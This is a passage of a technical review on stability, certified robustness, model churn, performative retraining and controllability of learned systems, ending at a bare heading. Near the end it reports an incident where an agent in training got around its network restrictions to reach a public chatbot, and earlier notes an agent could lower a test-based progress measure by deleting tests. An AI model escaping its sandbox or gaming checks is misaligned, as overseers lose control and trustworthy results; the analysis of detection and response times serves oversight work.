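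Yarbrough and colleagues build the Lyapunov function V from ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and return zero for negative ones. Such a network is linear, up to a constant, on each of many flat-sided pieces. V is positive on a piece if it is positive at the corners, apart from the equilibrium. Its slope is constant on each piece, so only the system's own dynamics complicate checking whether V decreases. Even so, they prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so all known methods need exponential time in the worst case.

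Checks are especially hard close to the equilibrium, where both V and its decrease approach zero. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) leaves a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium out of the check and therefore does not claim asymptotic stability. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the set V(x) ≤ c₁ and proves that every trajectory starting in a larger set V(x) ≤ c₂ enters the small one in finite time and stays there. This is ultimate boundedness, as with the 1.4ε band around the lane centre.

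Verification that skips the neighbourhood of the target is enough for many purposes, but it cannot detect when the target is not an equilibrium. Li and colleagues found this flaw in controllers produced by two earlier methods, so the claimed convergence to the target was false. *LLM2Cert* (2026), which has language models write certificates for other software to check, notes the same flaw in a published path-tracking controller. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) also covers the neighbourhood, for a magnetically suspended iron ball with three state variables. A solver confirmed the Lyapunov conditions away from the equilibrium, and the eigenvalues of the linearised loop established stability close to it.

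### What researchers have certified

The table lists results for loops with neural controllers. The running times are only roughly comparable, because they were measured on different computers and some include training.

| System | State variables | What the researchers established | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Asymptotic stability | 11 s | Yarbrough and colleagues |
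| Vehicle on a circular path | 2 | Convergence to a neighbourhood of the path | 1–3 min, with training | Ledesma Martin and Pauli |
| Pendulum, path tracking and two others | 2 | Convergence to a small set | 3–4 s, verification only | Li and colleagues |
| Robot arm with two joints | 4 | Asymptotic stability | 53 min | Yarbrough and colleagues |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Convergence to a small set | 21 h, verification only | Li and colleagues |
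| Quadrotor drone in a vertical plane | 6 | The state never leaves a certain set | 58 h, verification only | Li and colleagues |
| Quadrotor drone in three dimensions | 12 | No proof; all sampled trajectories converged | – | Li and colleagues |

Progress on verifying small systems has been fast. Li and colleagues verified two-variable systems in 3 to 4 seconds, while dReal, an older solver, needed between 2 minutes and 11 hours for the same systems. But with four variables, their verification took most of a day. Other factors besides the number of variables also make verification difficult. Yarbrough and colleagues certified a nine-variable epidemic model with no neural controller in 17 seconds.

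The certified regions vary a great deal in size. For the cart and pole, Li and colleagues certified a region more than 330 times as large as the previous best, but it filled less than 1 per cent of the range of states used in training. For the vehicle on a circular path, Ledesma Martin and Pauli verified the decrease of V over a square of area 36 (in metres times radians), apart from the small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The certified part of the region of attraction averaged 13.6 with their best type of network, compared with 12.1 for a quadratic function of the kind Yin and colleagues used. When Ledesma Martin and Pauli enlarged the verified square without retraining, the figure rose to 56 for the quadratic function but only 24 for the best network. On the pendulum, the network's region was much larger, at 821 compared with 324. It is therefore worth trying both a learned Lyapunov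 function and a quadratic one.

For the six-variable drone, Li and colleagues checked V only in an extremely thin shell around a set. V falls throughout the shell, so no trajectory can cross it outwards, but behaviour inside the set remains unproven. Plots in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) suggest that a similar drone in light wind converges to within 0.12 of its target, but the state space extends only 0.4 to either side horizontally.

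In a system with twelve variables, Li and colleagues still found states at which V did not fall as required. They then simulated more than a million trajectories from random starting states, and all converged. If the samples were independent, this gives 95 per cent confidence that at most about 3 in a million starting states fail. This is good evidence, but it is statistical, like the evidence the camera model needs. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) likewise relies on a million sampled starting states for a drone under changing disturbances. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses a twelve-variable drone to study a more limited question, whether its altitude reaches a given band within a fixed time. Even a proof that it does would not establish what happens afterwards.

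All these proofs are about equations that may not describe the machine accurately. Ledesma Martin and Pauli, for instance, replace continuous motion with steps of 0.05 seconds. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) goes further and replaces a drone's equations with a small neural network trained to imitate the drone. A proof on this benchmark would show that the controller stabilises the network. To apply that proof to the drone, someone would also have to bound the difference between the network and the drone, much as ε bounds the camera error.

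### Bounding the error of learned perception

No comparable proof is available for a modern camera model. According to the National Academies, verification methods lag current perception models by orders of magnitude, since researchers mostly test the methods on small image collections. The practical alternative is to measure the model's error, treat it as a disturbance, and prove that the rest of the loop can tolerate it. Dean and colleagues did this in 2020 for linear systems with known equations, using a learned model to extract position from images.

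In the lane-keeping example, engineers might photograph the road from positions 5 cm apart, up to 50 cm either side of the centre, and find that the largest error is 6 cm. To cover the positions in between, they must assume a limit on how quickly the error changes, for example 0.4 cm for each centimetre of movement. No position is more than 2.5 cm from a photographed one, so the error can be at most 1 cm larger than the largest measured, and ε is 7 cm. From the edge of the tested range, the vehicle then moves to at most 0.5 × 50 + 0.7 × 7 = 29.9 cm from the centre, so it cannot leave the range. It settles within 1.4 × 7 = 9.8 cm of the centre.

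The proof is sound if its assumptions hold. The doubtful assumption is that the error depends only on position, since light, weather and road paint also affect the image. Engineers would have to repeat the measurements in each condition, and they cannot photograph every combination. A finite set of photographs also cannot prove that the smoothness limit is high enough, though it can show that the limit is too low. The National Academies see promise in generative models that learn how changes in conditions, such as weather, alter images. A verifier could then check the camera model against all the changes the generative model can produce, but the result would depend on how accurately the generative model represents weather.

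### Loops of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model use tools, such as a command line, and returns the results to the model as text. It is a feedback loop because each action changes what the model reads next. The National Academies consider it infeasible to scale existing verification methods to language models. Analyzing stability poses a more basic problem, because researchers have not agreed on what the state is or how to measure distance between states.

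An agent's state, in Kalman's sense, must contain enough information to predict what the loop will do next, so it would include the conversation so far, the files the agent can change, and the condition of any outside service it has used. This state has no fixed size, and whoever runs the agent can see only part of it. Distance between states is also hard to define. Deleting the word "not" from an instruction barely changes the text but may reverse what the agent does, and two programs with hardly a line in common may do the same job. There is usually no single equilibrium either, because many different end states would count as a finished task.

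For a narrow task, one can try to choose a Lyapunov function V directly. If an agent is repairing a program, V could be the number of failing tests. If V fell at every step, the agent would finish in at most as many steps as there were failing tests at the start. But a sensible repair often breaks several tests before it fixes them, and an agent can also lower V by deleting tests.

Ullrich and colleagues recently tried to define a stability condition that does not depend on a physical state. The condition does not cover an ordinary transformer by itself, but it could be applied to an agent's whole loop, because the conversation and the files act as memory. An agent that repeats the same failing command forever would then count as stable, because its way of responding does not change. They leave it to future work to make their definitions concrete for particular classes of AI system.

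## Stability of a learned model when its inputs or training data change

Model stability, as distinct from the stability of a loop, covers at least four properties, which differ in what changes.

| What changes | Usual name | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | Lipschitz bound, certified robustness | ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ |
| One training example | Uniform stability | Change in loss on any case ≤ β |
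| The training run or version | Churn | P(f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)) |
| The data, in response to the model | Performative stability | θ* minimises the average loss on D(θ*) |

Here F is a model's numerical output, f₁ and f₂ are the answers of two versions of a model, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model can satisfy one of these formulas and fail another, so anyone who claims that a model is stable has to state which change the claim covers.

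### Small changes to the input

The size of a change to an image is usually measured by its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Suppose the camera model's estimate moves by at most L = 2 cm per unit of this norm. An attacker who can change each image by up to 0.5 can then shift the estimate by at most 1 cm. Since the vehicle settles within 1.4 times the largest camera error, the attack moves the vehicle by at most another 1.4 cm.

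A classifier needs a further step, because its answer jumps from one class to another. It computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the subject, give the radius within which the answer cannot change:

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

The √2 appears because one score can rise while the other falls. With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the radius is 0.28. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the result for other norms.

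*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing the Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard, so engineers multiply the bounds of the separate layers instead. Twenty layers with a bound of 1.5 each give a product above 3,000, which makes the certified radius tiny. Designers therefore build layers with L = 1, for example from orthogonal matrices, which preserve a vector's length. They also have to train for a wide gap between the class scores, or the certified radius will be correct but close to zero.

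A wide gap between the top two scores is not enough to make a prediction stable. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one small photograph. In an ordinary network, the top class led by 10.2 points, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 erased that lead. A network with a Lipschitz constant L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, so no smaller change could alter its prediction. The researchers also point out that attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite L, and they know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

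Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by leaving the network alone and changing how it answers. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer stays the same within the radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

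where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most frequent classes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01,

R = 0.25 · (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The proof uses the worst network consistent with these probabilities. That network divides the images with a flat boundary, perpendicular to the attacker's change and 2.326 standard deviations from the image. A change of size 1.16 moves the image exactly to this boundary, where the two classes are equally likely. The argument holds for any network design, and if only the two probabilities are known, no larger radius can be guaranteed.

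Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Claiming with 99.9 per cent confidence that p_A is at least 0.99 takes 688 noisy copies that all receive the same answer, and more if any receive a different one. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that certification usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per image. At 20 images a second, the lane-keeping vehicle would need up to several hundred thousand evaluations a second. If one certificate in a thousand were wrong, about the highest rate that researchers usually accept, the vehicle would receive a wrong one every 50 seconds on average.

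Most networks also perform badly on noisy images. A common remedy is to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before passing it to an ordinary classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the cleaned images differ more from the originals as the noise increases. They retrained the classifier on the noise patterns that caused it the most errors, and reported higher certified accuracy than any earlier method on three standard image datasets.

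### What certificates cover, and how far they have come

A radius of 1.16 sounds abstract. Cohen and colleagues explain that a change of size 1 could alter a single pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels. A strip of paint on the asphalt that changes 1,000 pixels by 100 levels has a size of

√1000 · 100/255 ≈ 12.4

which is more than ten times the certified radius. Turning the camera slightly can change even more pixels, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the general point that certificates of this kind are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

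They raise a second objection that seems to me more serious for a safety argument, because a larger radius would not answer it.

A certificate applies to the image the model receives, whether or not someone has tampered with it. If paint on the road has already led the camera model to the wrong answer, the certificate guarantees that slightly different images would get the same wrong answer. Attackers can also use certificates to narrow their search, by ruling out changes that wouldn't alter the model's answer.

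*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends research on certified robustness. It treats resistance to small input changes as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, and argues that proofs end the cycle of new attacks breaking new defences. This case is reasonable within limits. A camera model that fails the requirement is clearly unfit to face an attacker, but one that passes still needs separate evidence that it can handle paint, stickers and different camera angles.

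Smoothing and Lipschitz networks are the leading methods for changes of bounded Euclidean size, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The table shows results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius.

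| Method | Radius | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 67 | 49 |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 1.0 | 57 | 37 |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 2.0 | 57 | 19 |
| Lipschitz network, 2026 | 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| Lipschitz network, 2026 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The Lipschitz results come from Hu and colleagues, whose largest network has 2 billion parameters. At radius 1, it improved on earlier Lipschitz networks by 8 percentage points but remained well below Cohen and colleagues' smoothing result from seven years earlier. But its certificates need only one evaluation and involve no sampling error. Small images are easier, and on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Hu and colleagues reached 81.7 per cent at radius 0.14 and 55.8 per cent at 0.42.

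The programs that issue certificates can also contain mistakes. Brau and colleagues describe a widely used method that approaches a layer's bound from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code of one certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42 per cent of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

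### One training example more or less

A robustness certificate for one model does not carry over to a model trained on slightly different data. Suppose a classifier gives each image the label of the most similar training image. Only one training image is labeled "snow", and the nearest other training image is at a distance of 10. The classifier then labels every image within a distance of 5 of the snowy image "snow". If the snowy image is deleted from the training set, the retrained classifier gives that same image a different label.

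Bousquet and Elisseeff, in *Stability and Generalization* (2002), defined a property that rules this out. Let A(S) be the model that an algorithm A learns from a set S of m examples, and S∖i the same set without example i. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β

for every training set S, every example i and every case z, where ℓ is the loss. The nearest-image classifier has the worst possible β, because deleting the snowy image raises the loss there from 0 to 1.

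Uniform stability matters because it limits how misleading the training loss can be. A model usually does better on its training examples than on new cases, since those examples shaped it. Replacing one of them amounts to a deletion and an addition, so it changes the loss by at most 2β. It follows that the expected loss on new cases exceeds the training loss by at most 2β on average. Bousquet and Elisseeff also proved a bound for a single training set. If the loss lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

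test loss ≤ training loss + 2β + (4mβ + M) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

With m = 10,000 training examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the added terms come to about 0.06 if β = 1/m, which is a useful guarantee. They rise to about 4.9 if β = 1/√m, and the bound is then useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. Feldman and Vondrák, and later Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, proved sharper bounds that remain informative for β = 1/√m when the training set is large enough.

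Bousquet and Elisseeff showed that β is of order 1/m for linear and kernel methods that add a penalty λ‖w‖² on the size of the weights w. If the inputs have norm at most 1 and the loss changes no faster than the prediction, β is at most 1/(2λm). A stronger penalty lowers β but also limits how closely the model can fit the data.

This theory does not fit deep networks well. Hardt, Recht and Singer showed in 2016 that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, is uniformly stable under certain conditions, but for the non-convex losses of neural networks their bound grows with the number of training steps. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on random labels. The networks learned the labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images. With ten classes, the gap between training and test error is then about 0.9, so β must be at least 0.45. Since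 β covers every possible training set, it is just as large for the same algorithm when the labels are correct. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for networks that generalise well in practice.

A small β may not be desirable. If only one training image shows a yellow temporary lane marking, engineers want the model to learn from it, so deleting that image has to change the model's behavior. Feldman and Zhang estimated in 2020 that image networks get many unusual training examples right only because those examples were in the training set. For safety work, measuring which examples have a large influence may be more useful than requiring that none do.

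### A new training run or version

The nearest-image classifier depends heavily on single examples, but two copies built from the same data give identical answers. Two neural networks trained on the same data can give different answers, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. *Launch and Iterate* (Milani Fard et al., 2016) studies the resulting churn, which is the share of cases on which two versions disagree.

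Two versions can disagree only where at least one is wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, it follows that

|e₁ − e₂| ≤ churn ≤ e₁ + e₂

Two models that are each 95 per cent accurate can disagree on anything from 0 to 10 per cent of cases. If there are only two classes and the errors are independent, they disagree on 9.5 per cent. An upgrade from 95 to 96 per cent accuracy changes between 1 and 9 per cent of the answers. If it changes 9 per cent, then on a million cases the new version corrects 50,000 mistakes and makes 40,000 new ones. Someone who had learned where the old version fails would have to learn where the new one does.

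Churn can be measured without labels by running both versions on the same images. For the camera model, which returns a distance, one could count the images on which the two versions differ by more than 5 cm. Milani Fard and colleagues reduced churn by training the new version partly to reproduce the old one's predictions. The new version could also learn the old one's mistakes this way, so they tried using the old predictions only where these were correct.

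Churn on ordinary test data can be low even when two models have learned to use different cues. Suppose the lane marking and the kerb run parallel in all the training images, so either is enough to find the lane centre. One training run may produce a model that follows the marking, and another may produce a model that follows the kerb. Both have the same test accuracy, and both may respond smoothly to small changes in the image. But at roadworks where a temporary marking runs 40 cm from the old line, their estimates of the lane centre differ by 40 cm.

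D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem underspecification in a 2020 paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of an image network that differed only in the random seed. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on images with blur, altered contrast and similar corruptions. Engineers therefore need to measure churn separately in each of the intended operating conditions, including the rare ones. (Noticing in use that conditions have changed is a problem of observability.)

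### The same language model on the same prompt

A single trained model can give different outputs for the same input. Language models usually pick each token, a word or part of a word, at random according to its computed probability. The text often still varies between runs when a parameter called temperature is set to zero, even though this setting makes the program always choose the most probable token and should therefore produce the same text every time.

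In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

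The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can slightly affect the sum. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects that order. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the small difference in the sum can reverse their ranking, and every later token is based on a different text. He and colleagues rewrote the relevant operations so that the order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten operations increased generation time from 26 to 42 seconds.

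When a model's output for the same input varies, the change in wording is often harmless, but the answer can change too. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model varied by up to 9 per cent at temperature zero, depending on the number and type of processors and how many requests they handled together. Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times each on eight tasks, with settings meant to make them deterministic, and found that accuracy varied by up to 15 per cent between runs.

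Average accuracy does not show this variation. Suppose one model always answers the same 80 per cent of questions correctly, and another answers each question correctly with probability 0.8. Both average 80 per cent, but if each question is asked five times, the first model answers 80 per cent of them correctly every time and the second only 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Evaluators can measure this difference only by repeating each prompt. Removing the rounding effect would make a run reproducible, which helps with debugging, but a small change to the prompt could still change the answer.

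### Retraining on data that the model has influenced

Some models change the data on which their developers will later retrain them. If a navigation service forecasts a delay, drivers avoid the road and the delay shrinks. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse what happens when developers keep retraining on the latest data:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ(t))

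A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on three quantities. The sensitivity s is the furthest that the data distribution can move per unit of change in θ, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum. The third, b, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data and the parameters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the condition for convergence, which in this notation is

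s < γ/b

The loss must also be strongly convex, meaning its curvature is at least γ everywhere. Retraining then converges to a unique stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most s·b/γ. If an assumption fails, retraining may still converge, but this is not guaranteed.

Suppose the navigation service publishes a single forecast θ for a road, in minutes, and retrains by setting θ to the average of the latest travel times. This minimises the loss ½(z − θ)², where z is a travel time, so γ and b are both 1 and the condition is s < 1. Suppose also that each extra minute in the forecast shortens the average travel time by s minutes, and that a forecast of 20 minutes produces an average of 20 minutes. The first forecast is 24 minutes.

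| Round | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1.2 | s = 1.2, with data from the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 18 | 16 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| 2 | 21 | 24 | 25.8 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 16 | 13.1 | 22.6 |
| 4 | 20.3 | 24 | 28.3 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 19.9 | 16 | 10.0 | 19.6 |

With s = 0.5, the forecast settles at 20 minutes. With s = 1 it alternates forever, and with s = 1.2 the swings grow. The model still has the other three kinds of stability, because its forecast doesn't depend on its input, a single travel time has little effect on an average over thousands, and recomputing the average from the same data gives the same forecast.

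The last column uses equal amounts of data from the two most recent rounds, and the forecast converges again even though s is above 1. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. Old data can help even when they no longer describe current conditions.

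Repeated retraining can converge to a bad result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes problems in which the only stable point is the worst possible choice. In its example, this happens whenever s exceeds γ/(2b). Suppose a video site promotes a topic with strength θ, between 0 and 1, at a cost of θ²/2. The site earns θz, where z is viewers' interest in the topic, and promotion creates interest, so z = 0.75θ. Each retraining treats the current interest as fixed and chooses θ = z, which reduces θ by a quarter. The site ends up at θ = 0 with no profit, although its profit, 0.25θ², is highest at θ = 1.

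Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition, because their loss is not strongly convex in the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly avoids this problem by letting the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. This is also more realistic, since drivers respond to a forecast without seeing the model's weights. Both versions require knowing the sensitivity s. Developers can estimate it by deploying different models and comparing the resulting data, but for a fleet of vehicles this would mean testing several camera models in traffic.

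## Controllability of systems with learned components

A stable loop corrects small disturbances by itself. If a disturbance is too large, or the learned component fails, someone or something else has to bring the system back. Engineers call a system controllable if this is possible, but they use the word in at least three senses.

In control theory, controllability concerns which states a system can reach with the right inputs. Kalman's rank test determines whether a linear system with unbounded inputs is controllable. In ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, controllability means a driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time. In ISO/IEC 22989, which defines terms for AI, it means that a person or another external agent can intervene in an AI system's functioning.

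| Sense | Who acts | Form of the answer | Question for the lane-keeping vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control theory | Whoever or whatever sets the inputs | A set of states | From which deviations can steering bring it back to the centre? |
| ISO 26262 | The driver | One of four classes | How likely is a driver to prevent a crash if the camera model fails? |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Any authorised outside agent | The interventions that are possible | Can a driver or a backup program take over the steering? |

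Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability. The controllability classes run from C0, for events drivers can generally control, to C3, for events that are difficult or impossible to control. The three ratings together determine how strict the safety requirements are, so a carmaker faces weaker requirements if it can show that drivers will cope. Because the class applies to the event rather than the component, the same camera failure can have different ratings. It might be easy to handle on a slow, empty street and nearly impossible on a motorway bend.

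### States and transfers of control in TS 8200

The technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) uses the definition of controllability from ISO/IEC 22989 and adds two conditions. The system must represent its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. The controller can be a person or a program, but it always counts as external to the AI system.

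TS 8200 calls a state safe if it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or a loss of control. All other states are unsafe, including uncertain ones. In an out-of-control state, the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, perhaps because a connection has failed. A system can fail at its task while in a safe state. ISO/IEC gives the example of a credit-scoring system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant will not repay.

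Designers should choose states that last long enough to test, that qualified people can observe, and that defined operations can bring about. With deep learning, they may miss some of these states because they cannot determine all of a model's possible outputs in advance.

A controller acts through control points, such as a switch or a software function. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points, which TS 8200 calls disengagement, and another takes them over, which it calls engagement. Neither step includes steering, so a driver who grips the wheel of a drifting vehicle without turning it has engaged but has not corrected the drift. If the automation disengages before the driver engages, nobody is steering in the meantime.

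TS 8200 describes functional and non-functional tests of controllability, followed by validation, which can be partly retrospective. Testers should check that the system can move into each intended target state. Control counts as effective if it works as intended, uses the right control points and has acceptable side effects. For the lane-keeping vehicle, testers could trigger takeovers in each operating state and record whether the driver gets control, how long this takes and where the vehicle ends up.

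Some governments already require such tests. In Australia, *Statement 27* obliges government agencies to run controllability tests that verify human oversight and control. It lists what a logging test has to verify but gives no comparable detail for controllability. Little guidance may have been available, since *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found little research on scoring metrics for human oversight. For the lane-keeping vehicle, however, a measure of controllability follows from the equation of motion.

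### When a takeover comes too late

The earlier calculations put no limit on the steering. Suppose now that steering can shift the vehicle by at most 1 unit per step, where a unit is 20 cm. At a deviation of x, the drift adds 0.2x per step and full steering removes 1, so the deviation can shrink only if

0.2 |x| < 1, or |x| < 5

At a deviation of exactly 5, full steering just holds the vehicle where it is. Beyond 5, the vehicle moves outwards whatever the driver does.

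A vehicle at a deviation of 6 can still satisfy both conditions of TS 8200, because it reports its position correctly and carries out the instruction to steer fully inwards. Its deviation nevertheless grows to 6.2, and it is still not "out of control" under TS 8200's definition. An engineer who wants to know whether intervention will help therefore also needs the control-theory definition of controllability.

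Suppose the camera model starts returning zero when the deviation is 1, so the controller stops steering. The deviation after t steps is then 1.2ᵗ, which is 4.30 at the eighth step and 5.16 at the ninth. The takeover must therefore begin by the eighth step.

| Step | Deviation without takeover | Full steering from step 8 | Full steering from step 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4.30 | 4.30 | 4.30 |
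| 9 | 5.16 | 4.16 | 5.16 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 3.99 | 5.19 |
| 15 | 15.4 | 2.49 | 5.48 |
| 19 | 31.9 | 0 | 5.99 |

To turn this into a measure, let D be the number of steps until someone or something detects the failure, R the number of further steps until corrective steering begins, and U the largest steering movement still available. The deviation at takeover is then |x₀| · 1.2^(D+R), where x₀ is the deviation at the moment of failure. Holding the vehicle there takes 0.2 times that deviation, so the share of the steering left over to bring it back is

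M = 1 − 0.2 · |x₀| · 1.2^(D+R) / U

Recovery is possible if and only if M is above zero. The following cases all start from a deviation of 1.

| Detection, D | Response, R | Steering available, U | Deviation at takeover | Margin, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.49 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4.30 | 14% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5.16 | −3% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.49 | 0.5% |

Detecting a fault one step sooner helps exactly as much as responding one step sooner. The last case could be a backup motor with half the normal steering force. Recovery is still possible, but it takes 30 steps, and a slight gust of wind would prevent it.

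The formula assumes that the failed controller does nothing. If the camera model instead places the vehicle far to the wrong side, the controller steers fully outwards. The deviation then grows from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and the takeover has to begin by the second step.

The vehicle may also cause harm before it recovers. At a deviation of 4.30, it is 86 cm from the centre and may already have hit something. If it has to stay within 60 cm, the takeover must begin by the sixth step. At 20 steps per second, even eight steps last only 0.4 seconds. No driver can reliably notice a failure and respond that quickly, so this vehicle would need to switch to a backup automatically.

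Detection and response times vary from one failure to the next, and their averages can mislead. Suppose a monitor has an even chance of noticing the failure at each step, beginning with the first, and the response always takes three steps. On average, the takeover begins at the fifth step, three steps before a limit of eight. But the vehicle is lost whenever detection takes more than five steps, which happens in 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, of cases. A better measure is therefore the probability that M is above zero, for stated failures, starting deviations and operating conditions.

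### Vehicles without a driver

The ISO 26262 classes assume an attentive driver, so they do not directly apply to a driverless vehicle. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., 2026) proposes supplementing them with two other ratings. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand control to a fallback system that brings it to a minimal-risk condition, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. The fallback must do this within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can last before harm becomes possible. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's actions before they have to commit to a response.

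One recommendation for transferability is that testers record when the fault is detected, when the fallback starts, when the vehicle reaches the minimal-risk condition, and where it stops. They must also report the success rate with a confidence interval and state the type of fault and operating conditions it applies to. Stating the fault type is necessary because, in the lane-keeping example, the same vehicle allows eight steps for one camera fault and two for another.

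Shinde and colleagues base the transferability class on the lower end of the confidence interval, so strong claims require many tests. If all 30 injected faults end in a successful stop, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is at least 90 per cent. To claim 99 per cent, they need about 300 successes without a failure. Testing every combination of ten fault types and ten sets of operating conditions to that standard would take about 30,000 tests.

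They also distinguish the class that the design should achieve from the class that the tests support. A vehicle may be well designed to pull over and still have to stop in its lane because parked lorries block the shoulder. Drivers behind it then have to avoid it, which is one reason predictability matters.

To combine the two ratings, Shinde and colleagues number the transferability classes from 0 (best) to 3, then add 1 if predictability is in its second-worst class or 2 if it is in its worst, capping the total at 3. A vehicle with the best transferability and the worst predictability gets a 2. It would get a 3 under another rule they discuss, which uses the worse of the two ratings. They call their choice illustrative, and their classes have no numerical thresholds yet. The detailed record of times and success rates is the more useful part of the proposal, because a reader can check it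 without accepting either rule.

### Stopping a software agent

People also need to intervene when a language-model agent goes wrong. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user also assumes control of the task environment or of steps in the agent's work. Both require the designer to decide what happens to actions already in progress. If an agent is moving customer records between databases and deletes each record from the old one before writing it to the new one, stopping it immediately could lose a record, while letting it finish moving the current record would not. But if the agent is sending the records to the wrong company, letting it finish would give that company another record.

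An agent has no steering force to put in place of U, so the closest equivalent is what the operator can still stop or undo. An operator can shut down a process on the company's own servers, revoke passwords and restore files from a backup, but cannot recall a message that someone outside the company has already read.

Detection and response times apply directly to systems with learned components. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training to work offline got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about 2.5 hours later. If an agent acted once every 10 seconds, it would take 90 actions before such an alert and about 900 after it. Faster detection would have made little difference here, since over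 90 per cent of the delay came after the alert. Operators can measure both times by planting a harmless violation and recording when the alert is raised and when the run stops.

### Which outputs a prompt can reach

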